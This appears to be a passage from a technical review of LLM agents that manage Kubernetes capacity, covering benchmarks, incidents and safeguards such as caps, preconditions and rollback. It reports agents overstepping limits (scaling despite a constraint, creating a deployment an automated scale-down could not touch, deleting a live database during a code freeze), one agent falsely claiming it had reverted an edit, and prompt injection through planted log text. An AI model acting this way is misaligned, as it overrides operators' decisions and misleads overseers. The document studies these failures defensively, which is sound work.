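The reasoning that the researchers published from one model, Qwen3-8B, suggests a cause. After the model went from one replica to two, the service still appeared unhealthy. With reasoning mode on, the model allowed for the possibility that the new pod might not be serving yet or that the metrics might be out of date, and it checked before doing anything else. Without that mode, it tended to jump to a larger number, such as five. Such a jump is the double ordering described in the previous section, which the model avoided in reasoning mode by checking whether its last change had taken effect.

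In Kubernetes, a deployment is the object that holds a service's replica count, and some agents tried to scale the wrong one. GPT-4o tried to scale a deployment that didn't exist. Qwen3-8B scaled the first deployment in alphabetical order, which belonged to another service.

The researchers then told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources.

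| Model | Trials with scaling | Trials past three replicas | With scaling, under the constraint | Past three, under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results show that Claude Sonnet 4 scaled up in every trial despite the constraint. Scaling up was the obvious remedy, so complying meant leaving the service unhealthy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied, while Qwen3-32B mostly did not. Because a written instruction changed the behaviour of some models a great deal and others hardly at all, it is a poor substitute for an enforced limit.

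In a second scenario, the agents had to keep their service available while an automated process scaled services down because the cluster was short of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 over-scaled in 90% of trials, after never doing so in the first scenario. In 40% of trials it created a separate deployment that the automated process could not scale down. This counts as completing the task in the benchmark, because the instruction was to keep the service available. In a company, the agent would have overridden a decision about which services should get scarce capacity.

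These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and each had only ten trials, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. Newer agents still overstep, however. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents given underspecified instructions for operations work overstepped an action boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

### Spending that nobody noticed

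In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues that users had filed about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. Two of the failures involved over-provisioning, and 14 involved exhausting the machine's resources.

In one of the over-provisioning cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the price tiers or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services. Nothing failed and no warning appeared, so the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. In one of the exhaustion cases, an agent detected a process using 401% CPU, or about four full cores, then started more servers.

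Two of the 547 cases involved over-provisioning, which probably understates how common it is. Users report what they notice, and they notice a deleted file much sooner than an oversized database. The collection can't provide a failure rate because nobody counted the tasks that went well. The most common complaint, in 221 of the cases, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint or instruction.

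### Telemetry that outsiders can influence

In the tests described so far, the metrics and logs were genuine, even when the agents misread them. But logs can also contain text written by an attacker. When a customer's request causes an error, the application typically logs the error along with what the customer typed. *LogJack* (2026) points out that this makes it trivially easy for an attacker to put chosen text into a cloud log. The text might look like a diagnosis or a suggested fix. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may follow the planted advice. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

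An attacker could plant messages in the text the agent reads to make it change capacity in either direction. If the agent wrongly concludes that a service is short of memory and needs many more replicas, it might raise the bill or use up a quota. An attacker might also try to convince the agent that most of the replicas are idle, so that it removes them before a busy period. Planted messages don't affect the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA) because it doesn't read text, although an attacker can still make it scale up by sending real traffic.

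*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading telemetry, which led operations agents to compromise their own clusters. Sanitising the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. Sanitising would probably be less effective against data that is correctly formatted but wrong, such as the usage figure of zero that led Google's automation to cut a storage quota in 2020.

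### Incidents in production

Accounts of AI-related outages often group together two kinds of failure. In one, an agent changes a running system. In the other, an AI writes faulty code that then goes through a company's normal release process. Only the first is directly relevant to agents that control capacity.

Al Hasan and Biswas report that an agent from the coding platform Replit ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze. As an example of outages from AI-generated code, Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI. Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, also came close to distributing unsafe code through a compromised release of its extension, but this was a security failure in the tool's distribution and did not involve the agent's judgement.

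Both failures occurred in one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a production service on Cloudflare without modifying anything existing. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then reported that it had reverted the edit when it hadn't. It also added a software library without checking that the platform could run it. The library crashed the production system and forced an emergency rollback. Testing the new code on the same platform before release would probably have caught the incompatibility. The configuration edit is closer to what a capacity agent does, since replica counts and limits are configuration too.

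None of these agents was adjusting the capacity of a service already in use. The closest case is the Azure database, but the agent chose its size while setting the system up. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* mentions a misconfigured agent that scaled pods indefinitely on a user's cluster, but it gives no date or source, so this is weak evidence. Such cases may also go unnoticed for longer, because a service with too many replicas usually produces a larger bill rather than an outage.

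## Bounded actions: restricting what an agent can ask for

A limit set outside the agent prevents it from scaling pods indefinitely. A written instruction isn't enough, since some models scaled up even after researchers told them not to. Operators can enforce the limit in Kubernetes itself or in software that checks the agent's requests before they reach the cluster.

### One proposal, from planner to executor

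In ARBITER, the planner proposes typed actions, and only the executor can change the cluster. The action format has no field for a free-form command.

Suppose the timeline service is slow and a language model proposes one more replica. The proposal names the action, the target and the amount. It also states the conditions that should hold first, the expected effect, the model's confidence, how long to observe the result, and what should trigger a rollback. Habibi and Leon-Garcia describe what happens next:

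1. The validator parses the proposal and rejects it if a required field is missing.
2. It checks the action against an allow-list of action types, and the target against a deny-list of services that no planner may change.
3. It checks the amounts against a budget with separate maximums for replicas, CPU, memory and evictions.
4. It reads the confidence figure. Below a threshold, 0.95 in the deployed version, the plan needs a person's approval.
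5. Further checks compare the plan with the current state of the cluster.
6. The executor saves the current replica count and then changes it, on the named service only.

The confidence check is the weakest of these, because the planner supplies the figure itself and a model can be confidently wrong. (In the experiments it made no difference, since every plan needed approval.)

The executor also takes as little as it can from the proposal. Models sometimes filled in the wrong namespace (the subdivision of a cluster that holds one team's or application's objects), but this had no effect because the executor reads the namespace from its own configuration.

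The planner can choose from four actions:

| Action | Most it can change | What the executor edits |
|---|---|---|
| Add a replica | 1 replica | The service's replica count |
| Resize CPU | 0.1 CPU (100m) | The CPU settings in the pod template |
| Evict a pod | 1 pod | That pod, through Kubernetes' eviction interface |
| Roll back a release | No added capacity | The program version |

The list of actions restricts the agent by leaving out replica removal. A planner therefore can't remove a service's standby capacity to save money, but a person or another controller has to remove any replica that turns out to be useless.

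The CPU cap applies to each container, so the total CPU that one action can reserve grows with the number of containers. In a live test on a second demonstration shop, the resize added 100 millicores to every front-end container. On a service with 40 single-container replicas, the same permitted action would reserve another four cores.

### Testing the validator

Habibi and Leon-Garcia passed 78 recorded model outputs through the validator. It allowed 77 and denied one, a request for three replicas when the budget was one. ARBITER also rejected all 11 adversarial inputs they wrote, which included a request for 99 replicas, a CPU request of 50,000m, malformed text, an empty proposal and unknown actions such as deleting a namespace.

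The validator is ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input, so the variety of inputs matters more than their number. The adversarial examples listed in the paper are all malformed, unknown or oversized, which is what the code checks for. A mistaken agent is more likely to send a well-formed, modest proposal that is wrong.

The 77 passes are also weak evidence of the models' judgement. At least 30 of the 78 outputs answered incidents with a planted faulty release, where the correct action was a rollback and there was no capacity figure to get wrong. In the noisy-neighbour incident described earlier, the hand-written rules favoured adding CPU, which was within the budget even though moving the pod was the better repair. The tests checked each proposal separately, so they don't cover a series of permitted actions.

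### SAIR: continuous autoscaling within caps

ARBITER's planner proposes one repair at a time, whereas *SAIR* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model continuous control of capacity. Its system manages machine-learning services built as a chain of stages. The first prepares the input, the next runs a neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), and the last collects the results.

Every 30 seconds, SAIR sends the language model each stage's size, queue length and utilisation, along with up to 15 earlier decisions and their scores. The model returns target sizes. It has no training specific to this task and learns only from the examples in its prompt.

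To collect varied examples, SAIR sometimes ignores the model and tries a random change. The chance of this starts at 15% per round and falls to 5%, which is still about six random attempts an hour on a running service. The scoring formula also gives a bonus for large changes while latency is above its target, and it counts reductions as well as increases. A design that deliberately produces some random and some large changes depends heavily on its caps:

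| Setting | Cap |
|---|---|
| Replicas | At most 2 more per step, and 1 to 8 per stage |
| CPU | 500m per step |
| Memory | 256 MB per step |
| Time between increases | At least 60 s |
| Time between reductions | At least 120 s |

Su and colleagues compared SAIR with a fixed allocation, the HPA, the VPA and a latency-threshold rule, using four pipelines and three traffic patterns. SAIR had the lowest p99 latency, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations, and its latency was up to 50% lower than the next best. The researchers reported that it typically cost 30% to 60% less than the next best. That saving depends on other workloads using the GPU capacity SAIR frees, so a customer who pays for whole GPUs would save less.

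These are good results, but the language model's contribution is uncertain. Under steady load, a simple program that repeated the stored decision from the most similar past situation had a mean p99 latency of 125.7 ms, versus 136.4 ms for SAIR. When the load rose by a factor of 1.7, latency was again comparable, but SAIR had four to eight times fewer timeouts in two of three paired runs. The researchers also measured the effect of parts of SAIR by removing or altering them one at a time, but they did not do this for the caps.

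### Clamping an excessive proposal, or refusing it

When a proposal exceeds a cap, SAIR reduces it to the nearest allowed value, which engineers call clamping. For a proposed change of $\Delta$ replicas, it carries out

$$\Delta' = \max(-1,\ \min(2,\ \Delta))$$

If the model outputs a target of 30 replicas for a stage that has three, SAIR computes a change of +27, clamps it to +2 and runs five replicas. ARBITER would reject the same target and leave the service at three.

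Clamping works well when the model is right about the direction and wrong about the amount, because the service immediately gets part of the change it needs. The plan that ARBITER denied for requesting three replicas may have been such a case, and one replica would have been within the budget.

However, clamping a nonsensical request to the allowed limit still changes the running service. A request for 99 replicas more likely comes from a faulty measurement or a planted instruction than from a need for two more pods. Refusing it leaves the service unchanged and gives an engineer a reason to investigate.

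Clamping can defeat the purpose of a proposal that changes two settings at once. Suppose a controller with SAIR's caps receives a proposal to replace four pods of 1,000m with eight pods of 500m, which keeps the total at 4 cores. The 500m CPU cut is within the cap and goes through in full, but the increase of four replicas exceeds its cap and is reduced to two. The service ends up with six pods of 500m, or 3 cores, which is a quarter less capacity than before.

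Third, clamping hides bad proposals. When Su and colleagues tried two other language models on one pipeline, the clamped actions were similar and p99 latency stayed within 5% of the original. This suggests that the caps make the choice of model less important, but an operator who logs only the clamped actions couldn't tell which model keeps proposing 30 replicas.

For incident repair, refusal is the better default if the software returns the reason and lets the planner try again. A second call to the model ARBITER used live would take about four seconds, which is short compared with many pods' startup times. Clamping suits a controller like SAIR, which decides again 30 seconds later, as long as the software refuses linked changes it can't carry out in full and logs the original request.

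### What caps cost during a surge

A cap slows down a correct agent as much as a mistaken one. If a service has $N_0$ replicas and needs $N^*$, with at most $s$ more per step and a wait of $c$ between steps, the shortest time from the first step to the last is

$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{N^* - N_0}{s} \right\rceil - 1\right) \times c$$

Going from one replica to eight under SAIR's caps takes four steps, to 3, 5, 7 and 8. The three 60-second waits between steps add up to 180 seconds, even if new replicas start instantly. The service is five replicas short for the first minute, three short for the second and one short for the third. If each replica serves 50 requests per second, 27,000 requests queue or fail.

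The HPA's default rules would allow five replicas in the first step and all eight after another 15 seconds, leaving 2,250 requests unserved. Slow steps are especially dangerous if clients retry, because the backlog may grow too large for extra replicas to clear.

The same delay is useful when the agent is wrong. If the apparent need for eight replicas came from a burst of CPU use at start-up, the capped agent would add only two in its first step, and CPU use could return to normal before the next.

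Like the HPA, SAIR removes capacity more slowly than it adds it. It removes at most one replica at a time, so going from eight to one takes at least 12 minutes. An operator can keep more replicas running before a predictable surge, which makes the cap on increases matter less.

### Bounds that Kubernetes enforces

Checks in the agent's own software don't help if the agent can reach the cluster another way. Kubernetes has bounds of its own, and each one stops a different error:

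| Bound | Error it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| HPA minimum and maximum | The HPA scaling too far in either direction | An agent's edit to the bounds themselves |
| ResourceQuota | One namespace taking over the cluster | One service using up its namespace's share |
| LimitRange | Pods that are far too large or too small | Too many pods of a permitted size |
| Admission policy | A replica count above a fixed number | The same change by a route the policy doesn't name |
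| Permission for the scale operation only | Edits to program versions, CPU, memory and other settings | Any replica count |

The HPA's maximum restricts only the counts that the HPA sets. If the maximum is 10 and an agent sets the pod count directly to 30, Kubernetes starts creating the extra pods, and the HPA brings the count back to 10 at its next check. A maximum also doesn't correct a bad decision to scale up. In ARBITER's faulty-release test, the HPA scaled the faulty program to five copies, where the maximum stopped it.

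A ResourceQuota caps the total resources that pods in a namespace may reserve and, according to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, can also cap the number of objects. An example quota in Microsoft's *Resource Quotas & Limit Ranges* allows ten pods and 4 cores of CPU requests. Under that quota, checkout pods requesting 250m each would reach the pod limit first, with 2.5 cores reserved. If an agent raised each pod's request to 500m, the service would reach the CPU limit at eight pods.

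A LimitRange sets a minimum and maximum size for each container or pod, and can also restrict the ratio between limit and request. Kubernetes' *Configure Default Memory Requests and Limits for a Namespace* shows one that allows between 500 MiB and 1 GiB of memory. Under that range, Kubernetes refuses a container with a limit of 1.5 GiB or a request of 100 MiB. The minimum prevents a cost-saving agent from cutting requests to almost nothing. Kubernetes applies the same bounds to in-place resizes, and if it refuses one, the pod keeps its old size.

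According to Kubernetes' *Limit Ranges*, Kubernetes makes these checks when a pod is created or changed, and pods that are already running keep their sizes if an administrator tightens the range. An agent usually edits the deployment, which creates the pods later. It can therefore set a deployment to 30 replicas in a namespace with room for ten, be told the edit succeeded, and get only ten pods. The agent has to check how many pods exist as well as whether Kubernetes accepted the edit.

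Quotas and ranges can also bring back CPU limits that an operator has chosen to remove. A quota on total CPU limits requires every container to have a CPU limit, and a LimitRange with a CPU maximum but no default limit applies that maximum to any container that doesn't set its own limit. An operator who wants services to run without CPU limits can set the quota on CPU requests only.

An admission policy is a rule that Kubernetes evaluates before it accepts a change. The example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* rejects any deployment with more than five replicas. Unlike a quota, an admission policy refuses the edit itself, so the agent finds out at once.

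Restricting a change is difficult because policies must cover every route to it. KEDA, an add-on that scales services on events such as queue length, has its own maximum replica count. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* shows a policy that caps this maximum at ten, then adds a second policy for the HPA, deployments and the objects through which deployments manage their pods. A policy that names only deployments doesn't cover the scale operation, which changes a deployment's replica count without editing the rest of the deployment. ARBITER uses this operation to add replicas.

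Narrow permissions rely on the same separation. An administrator can let an agent use the scale operation on three named deployments and nothing else, so the agent can't change a program version, a memory limit or another team's service. But the permission doesn't limit the number of replicas, so the agent could still request 300 unless an admission policy also covers the scale operation. ARBITER's CPU resize needs broader access because it edits the pod template, which also holds the program version and environment variables. Kubernetes has a separate operation for resizing running pods that doesn't require this access, but replacement pods would return to the size in the template.

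Dashtbani and Tahvildari used several of these bounds in their autoscaler comparison. They put quotas and replica caps on the namespace, and changed the autoscalers' source code to limit the shopping-cart service to five replicas because its start-up burst had caused runaway scaling. They published no results without these changes, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the caps helped.

### Separate roles for reading and writing

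An agent needs wide read access to diagnose a problem but very little write access to repair it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides these permissions among four language-model agents. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands, such as fetching logs. The Executor can change the system, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. The Compressor summarises the output of the Probe and the Executor for the Observer.

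AOI's executor, unlike ARBITER's, uses a language model to write the command. The list of patterns therefore has to restrict commands in place of the typed format. A pattern that permits scaling without limiting the number of replicas would allow 300 as well as three.

The separation also only partly protects against instructions planted in logs. The Observer reads summaries of those logs, so planted text could still lead it to request a harmful repair. The Executor could then carry out that repair if it matched an approved pattern.

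Yang and colleagues argue that restricting actions also makes agents more successful, because it stops them from changing the system before they understand the fault. They tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 86 tasks on live Kubernetes clusters. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed seven of the 13 tasks that required a repair, Stratus three and a basic agent one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate permissions, because AOI also stores and summarises evidence differently. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same basic agent completed ten of the 13 repairs without AOI's division of roles. The results are reasonable evidence that separating the roles needn't make an agent less capable, but weak evidence that it makes an agent more capable.

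### Small steps that add up

If an agent may add one replica per action and acts once a minute, a service that starts with four replicas can have 64 an hour later. Every action stays within the limit because each check compares the proposed count with the current count, which already includes the earlier additions.

ARBITER's budget covers each action separately, so the running total depends on how often the controller acts and on the namespace's quota. SAIR limits the total number of replicas to eight, but its list of constraints has no maximum for CPU. Ten increases of 500m would take a replica from 500m to 5,500m, and eight such replicas would reserve 44 of the 64 cores in the main test cluster. The prompt tells the model how many cores there are, but it doesn't enforce a limit.

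Steps can also add up across services. Adding one replica to each of the 25 or so services in the social network application creates about 25 more pods, which a namespace quota would prevent but a cap on each service wouldn't.

Small reductions add up in the same way. SAIR's minimum of one replica would let an agent remove all the spare capacity a service needs to survive a crash. An operator should base the minimum on the failure the service has to survive, as with the regional ceiling on CPU use discussed earlier.

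A better bound limits the total change from a baseline that the agent can't move, such as the last replica count a person approved. If that count was 8 and the agent may change it by up to 50% in either direction, the service stays between 4 and 12 replicas no matter how many steps the agent takes.

### A permitted action on the wrong service

In the earlier example of the shop whose database is the bottleneck, the database accepts 200 connections and eight web replicas hold 20 each. If an agent proposes a ninth replica, the proposal passes every check, because the action is on the allow-list, the target isn't on the deny-list, the amount is within the cap and the namespace has room. But the new replica wouldn't relieve the bottleneck.

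The caps still limit the damage. If the agent adds one replica at a time, it can notice after each step that throughput hasn't improved. An operator who knows about the database can also set the service's maximum to nine, which leaves 20 connections for other programs. The limit of nine comes from the database's capacity, so a general cap on replicas would match it only by chance.

Su and colleagues tested SAIR in 200 scenarios where they slowed down one or more stages. It identified the bottleneck correctly in 86% of them, but in only about 70% of those with several slow stages. They write that the caps absorb these mistakes. This is plausible for the resources wasted by a single mistake, which are at most a couple of surplus replicas and some extra CPU and memory. But the slowdown continues for customers for at least another 30 seconds, until the next decision, and repeated mistakes can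 scale the wrong stage up to eight replicas while the real bottleneck stays short of resources.

ARBITER includes a check to prevent scaling the wrong service. If the trace shows that a downstream service dominates the delay, a language model's proposal to add a replica or CPU must name that service, or the software refuses to create the plan. This would stop an agent from scaling the front end when the timeline service is slow. But it also makes the agent depend on the trace, which has the blind spots described earlier. If the trace points to the wrong service, the check blocks the correct repair and permits the mistaken one. The check also covers only added replicas and CPU, so a proposal to evict a healthy pod or roll back a healthy release would pass.

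## Checks at the moment a change is applied

A cap is fixed, but whether a change is safe depends on the state of the cluster when it takes effect. Suppose an agent finds that a web service with eight replicas is slow, investigates for ten minutes and then sets the count to nine. The HPA has run 40 times in the meantime. If it has already scaled the service to twelve, the agent's change removes three pods during a surge. The ninth pod may also be unnecessary by then, because traffic has fallen or an engineer has rolled back the release that caused the slowness. Or another team may have used the rest of the namespace's quota, so the pod can't start.

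Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the term to language-model agents, which normally act as if nothing changes between one action and the next. An attacker can exploit this, but in a cluster the ordinary work of other programs is enough to cause the same problem.

### Preconditions for one extra replica

A precondition is a statement about the current state that must be true when a change takes effect. If it is false, the software refuses the change. The table gives a full set of preconditions for adding the ninth replica in the earlier example, where the database accepts 200 connections and each replica holds 20.

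| Precondition | What goes wrong otherwise | Where the current value is |
|---|---|---|
| The replica count is still 8 | The change undoes the HPA's scaling | The deployment |
| No rollout is in progress | Measurements mix the old and new versions | The deployment |
| The quota has room for one more pod | The pod never starts | The namespace's quota |
| At least 20 database connections are free | The new replica fails its requests | The database |
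| No other intervention is running | Two controllers order the same capacity | The executor's records |
| p99 latency is still above its target | The pod solves a problem that has gone | The monitoring system |

Kubernetes can test a value inside the deployment in the same operation that changes the deployment. Values outside the deployment can change between the check and the write. The 2025 DynamoDB outage involved such a gap. According to AWS, each address update was a transaction, which kept simultaneous writes consistent, but the transaction did not include the check for a newer plan.

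### ARBITER's gates

Just before applying an approved plan, ARBITER's executor makes four checks against the live cluster. If an action adds capacity, the namespace's quota must have room for it. If an action evicts a pod, the pod disruption budget must allow the loss. If the operator has set a maintenance window, the current time must fall inside it. The number of plans already under way must also be below a cap. Separately, the controller suppresses a plan if another with the same target and action type is still in progress.

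These gates cover two of the six preconditions in the table, the quota and other interventions. None of them would stop ARBITER from adding a replica when the database has no connections left or when latency has already recovered. Each typed action also states its own preconditions, but none of the gates that Habibi and Leon-Garcia list tests them.

ARBITER's semantic guard stops a language model from scaling the front end when the trace points to a downstream service. The guard runs before the plan exists, and ARBITER doesn't repeat it at execution, so a plan that waits an hour for approval still relies on the old trace.

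That trace can mislead even when it is fresh. ARBITER takes the critical path from the slowest request of the last 60 seconds. At 400 requests per second, this is one request in 24,000, and it may have been slow for a reason that didn't affect the others. If the database isn't instrumented and produces no traces, the time a service spends waiting for it looks like the service's own work. The guard would then accept more replicas of that service, which would only add connections to the overloaded database.

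Traces can also disappear during an overload. In one supporting run, ARBITER recorded no p99 measurements during four minutes of heavy CPU load and acted on CPU readings instead. The guard allows any target when no recent trace shows a downstream service.

### Three checks compared

A check can also be too strict, because clusters change constantly and most changes are irrelevant to what an agent is about to do. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error with a test system called ShiftGuard, which covers 16 operations, including scaling an overloaded job, rolling back a release and deleting a file. In each scripted trial, the proposal is correct for the state that the agent read. In most trials, another program then changes something before the proposal takes effect, and a check determines whether it goes ahead.

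The researchers compared three checks. An any-change check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. An object-version check blocks it if the object the agent wants to modify has changed. A safety-condition check tests again whether the facts that made the action safe are still true. In this example, the agent wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation:

| What happens after the agent's read | Any-change check | Object-version check | Safety-condition check |
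|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A program updates an audit field on the snapshot | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues ran 3,520 scripted trials of each check on a PostgreSQL database. None of the checks let an unsafe write through when the declared safety conditions covered the danger. With no check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe.

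Across the 1,600 harmless changes, the any-change check blocked the agent's action every time, the object-version check 80% of the time, and the safety-condition check never. The 80% comes from the test's design, since 1,280 of the changes touched the object itself. That proportion would differ in another system.

Strict checks needlessly block more attempts when other programs make changes more often. In a separate test, 16 programs kept changing records, 70% of their changes were harmless, and agents waited 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. With the safety-condition check, 77.8% of attempts finished safely, compared with 33.5% with the object-version check and 3.5% with the any-change check. An agent that investigates for minutes gives other programs far more time to change something. A Kubernetes deployment also gets a new version number when its count of ready pods changes, so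 an object-version check could reject repeated correct repairs while pods are crashing.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a program that checks the conditions and then writes in a separate step. When they forced a change between the check and the write, the program was no safer than one with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. ARBITER's gates also come before the write, so they probably leave a small risk of this kind.

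### Dangers that nobody declared

The safety-condition check relies on someone writing down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested it against five dangers that the declared conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it. The check missed all five in every trial. The any-change and object-version checks stopped three of them, because those three changed the object's version.

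One of the two dangers that all three checks missed involves capacity. An agent asks to scale a job, but another program uses up the shared quota first. The job's own record doesn't change, so its version stays the same, and nobody had listed the quota as a condition.

Adding the missing condition may not be enough. The other danger that escaped every check was deleting a file just as another job began to depend on it. The researchers made the delete command search for such dependencies first. This worked when the dependency was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which the deletion overlapped with the creation of the dependency. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first, which added about 0.2 ms.

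Kubernetes enforces its own quotas, but nothing comparable protects the database connections. Two agents could each see 20 free connections and each add a replica, even if the two replicas together need more than 20. Allowing only one intervention at a time works like a shared lock between the agents, but the HPA or an engineer working manually can still make changes at the same time.

ShiftGuard's test setting differs greatly from a production cluster. "Scaling" a job in this test means setting a field in a database row to four workers, with no pods to start and no customers waiting. The comparison of the checks used scripted proposals, so it doesn't depend on how capable the models were. The tests that used model output relied mainly on small open models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and those models' error rates are a poor guide to the error rates of current frontier models.

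### Who supplies the version number

The object-version check compares the object's current version with the version the agent read. If the model has to copy the version number into its proposal, it can copy it wrongly. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but the model writes 18. If another program then makes a change that moves the object to version 18 and makes the action unsafe, the numbers match and the write goes through anyway.

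When Zheng and colleagues used the version numbers that the models reported, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and its unsafe write rate was 14.7%. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly, and their rates were at or below 1.1%. When the software recorded the version as it served the read, no unsafe writes got through. Stronger models would probably miscopy less often, but the software already has the number, so there is no reason to get it from a model.

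The models' stated confidence didn't help either. It was barely better than chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones, and the models put 87% of proposals in the top confidence band. This is unsurprising because a model can't account for a change made after it reads the system's state. The result is another reason not to rely on a confidence threshold like ARBITER's.

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. The researchers told models that their action had been blocked, in cases where no retry was safe:

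| What the model received | Tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current data | 26.6% |
| "A precondition failed", with the current data | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The check still has to block these retries, but a good message saves time during an incident. Most of the benefit came from the current data and from explaining that a precondition had failed. Naming the condition added less than five points, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

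### What Kubernetes can check

Every Kubernetes object has a version number called resourceVersion. If a program replaces an object and supplies an outdated number, Kubernetes returns a conflict error. A patch, which edits only part of an object, gets this check only if the program includes the version number. Kubernetes requires programs to pass the number back unchanged, which is easier to guarantee in code than in a command that a model writes.

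Some commands can test a specific value instead. The JSON Patch format accepts conditions on the object's fields, and the standard scale command has a `--current-replicas` option for the same purpose, described in Kubernetes' *kubectl scale*. To add the ninth replica, an executor could run `kubectl scale --current-replicas=8 --replicas=9`, which fails if the HPA has already changed the count. Without `--current-replicas`, the command sets nine replicas whatever the count was.

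Kubernetes writes one object at a time and has no transactions across multiple objects. The executor therefore has to check the database connections and latency separately, as close to the time of the write as it can.

### Other programs that set the same field

A change can pass every check and still be overwritten a few minutes later by another program that sets the same field. Kubernetes records which program manages each field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a program that uses server-side apply gets a conflict if it tries to change a field that another program manages, unless it forces the change. Ordinary updates take over the field without a conflict, so an agent that uses them gets no warning that the HPA manages the replica count.

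Kubernetes recommends that controllers force their changes, because it assumes each one handles a limited set of fields. Deployment pipelines should pay attention to conflicts, because they can change anything. An agent with broad permissions is in the same position, so it should also stop at a conflict. Strimzi (2026), which runs the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, added support for field ownership because its software could get into an update loop with other programs.

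Tools that copy settings from a Git repository into the cluster can also undo an agent's work. Flux, for example, regularly compares the cluster with the repository and reverses any difference. If the repository sets four replicas and an agent raises the count to six, Flux restores four at its next comparison. Flux's example configuration uses a ten-minute interval, so the agent may have closed the incident before the count drops back.

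Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes an incident on a small cluster where the repository set a replica count far above the HPA's minimum. Each time Flux restored the higher count, the cluster autoscaler added a machine to hold the extra pods. The HPA then scaled the service back down, and the autoscaler removed the machine. The cycle repeated at every interval and became a SEV2 incident, a label for serious outages. StormForge, which sells automated resizing, warns customers that Flux will overwrite the HPA settings its product writes unless they configure Flux to ignore them.

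Argo CD, another of these tools, leaves live changes alone by default. If self-healing is on, it reverts them after about five seconds, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. If self-healing is off but automatic syncing is on, an agent's change may last until someone commits a new version of the files, perhaps a week later and for an unrelated reason.

Since August 2026, operators have been able to exclude single fields from Flux's corrections. If they exclude the replica count, Flux leaves it to the HPA or the agent but still restores program versions and other settings. However, Flux then no longer reverses a mistaken jump to 30 replicas. The agent could instead edit the file in the repository, for example to raise the HPA's minimum. The repository and the cluster would then agree, but customers would wait for the commit and Flux's next comparison before the extra pods began to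 start.

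## Rollback: what can be undone and what triggers it

A change that passes every check can still be useless or harmful. Rollback software records the settings before a change, watches a signal afterward, and restores the old settings if it decides from that signal that the change failed. The signal is the hardest part to get right, because a change can fail without anything looking broken.

### ARBITER's readiness trigger

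In ARBITER, by Habibi and Leon-Garcia, the executor saves the replica count and the containers' resource requests before it adds a replica or resizes CPU. It then watches whether the service's pods are ready, which in Kubernetes means able to receive traffic. If readiness deteriorates beyond a grace period within the observation window, the controller restores the saved values. ARBITER has no such monitor for evictions or release rollbacks, and it does not check whether the SLO recovered after any action.

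A readiness trigger catches some failures, such as a new pod that crashes on start-up. It misses ineffective scaling, because every new pod starts and runs normally. Pods can also look healthy when the service is broken. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a service was running the wrong program. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed.

Restoring the saved values can also go wrong. Suppose an agent raises the replica count from 8 to 9, and a surge then makes the HPA raise it to 14. If one pod fails and the controller restores the saved count of 8, it removes six pods that the surge needs. A rollback therefore needs its own precondition, here that the count is still 9. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a consistent snapshot can still contain a plan whose assumptions are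 out of date.

### Testing whether the change helped

A better trigger compares the service before and after the change, using both the SLO and the load on the suspected bottleneck. The table makes this comparison for adding a ninth replica to the shop described earlier, where each replica serves 50 requests per second and customers send 600.

| Measurement | Database can serve 400 per second | Database can serve 800 per second |
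|---|---|---|
| Pods ready | 8 of 8 → 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 → 9 of 9 |
| CPU use of the web pods | 100% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| Database load | 100% → 100% | 50% → 56% |
| Requests answered per second | 400 → 400 | 400 → 450 |

Readiness is the same whether or not the replica helped. CPU use is misleading because it improves only when the replica did not help. The number of requests answered shows whether the replica helped, and the database load suggests why.

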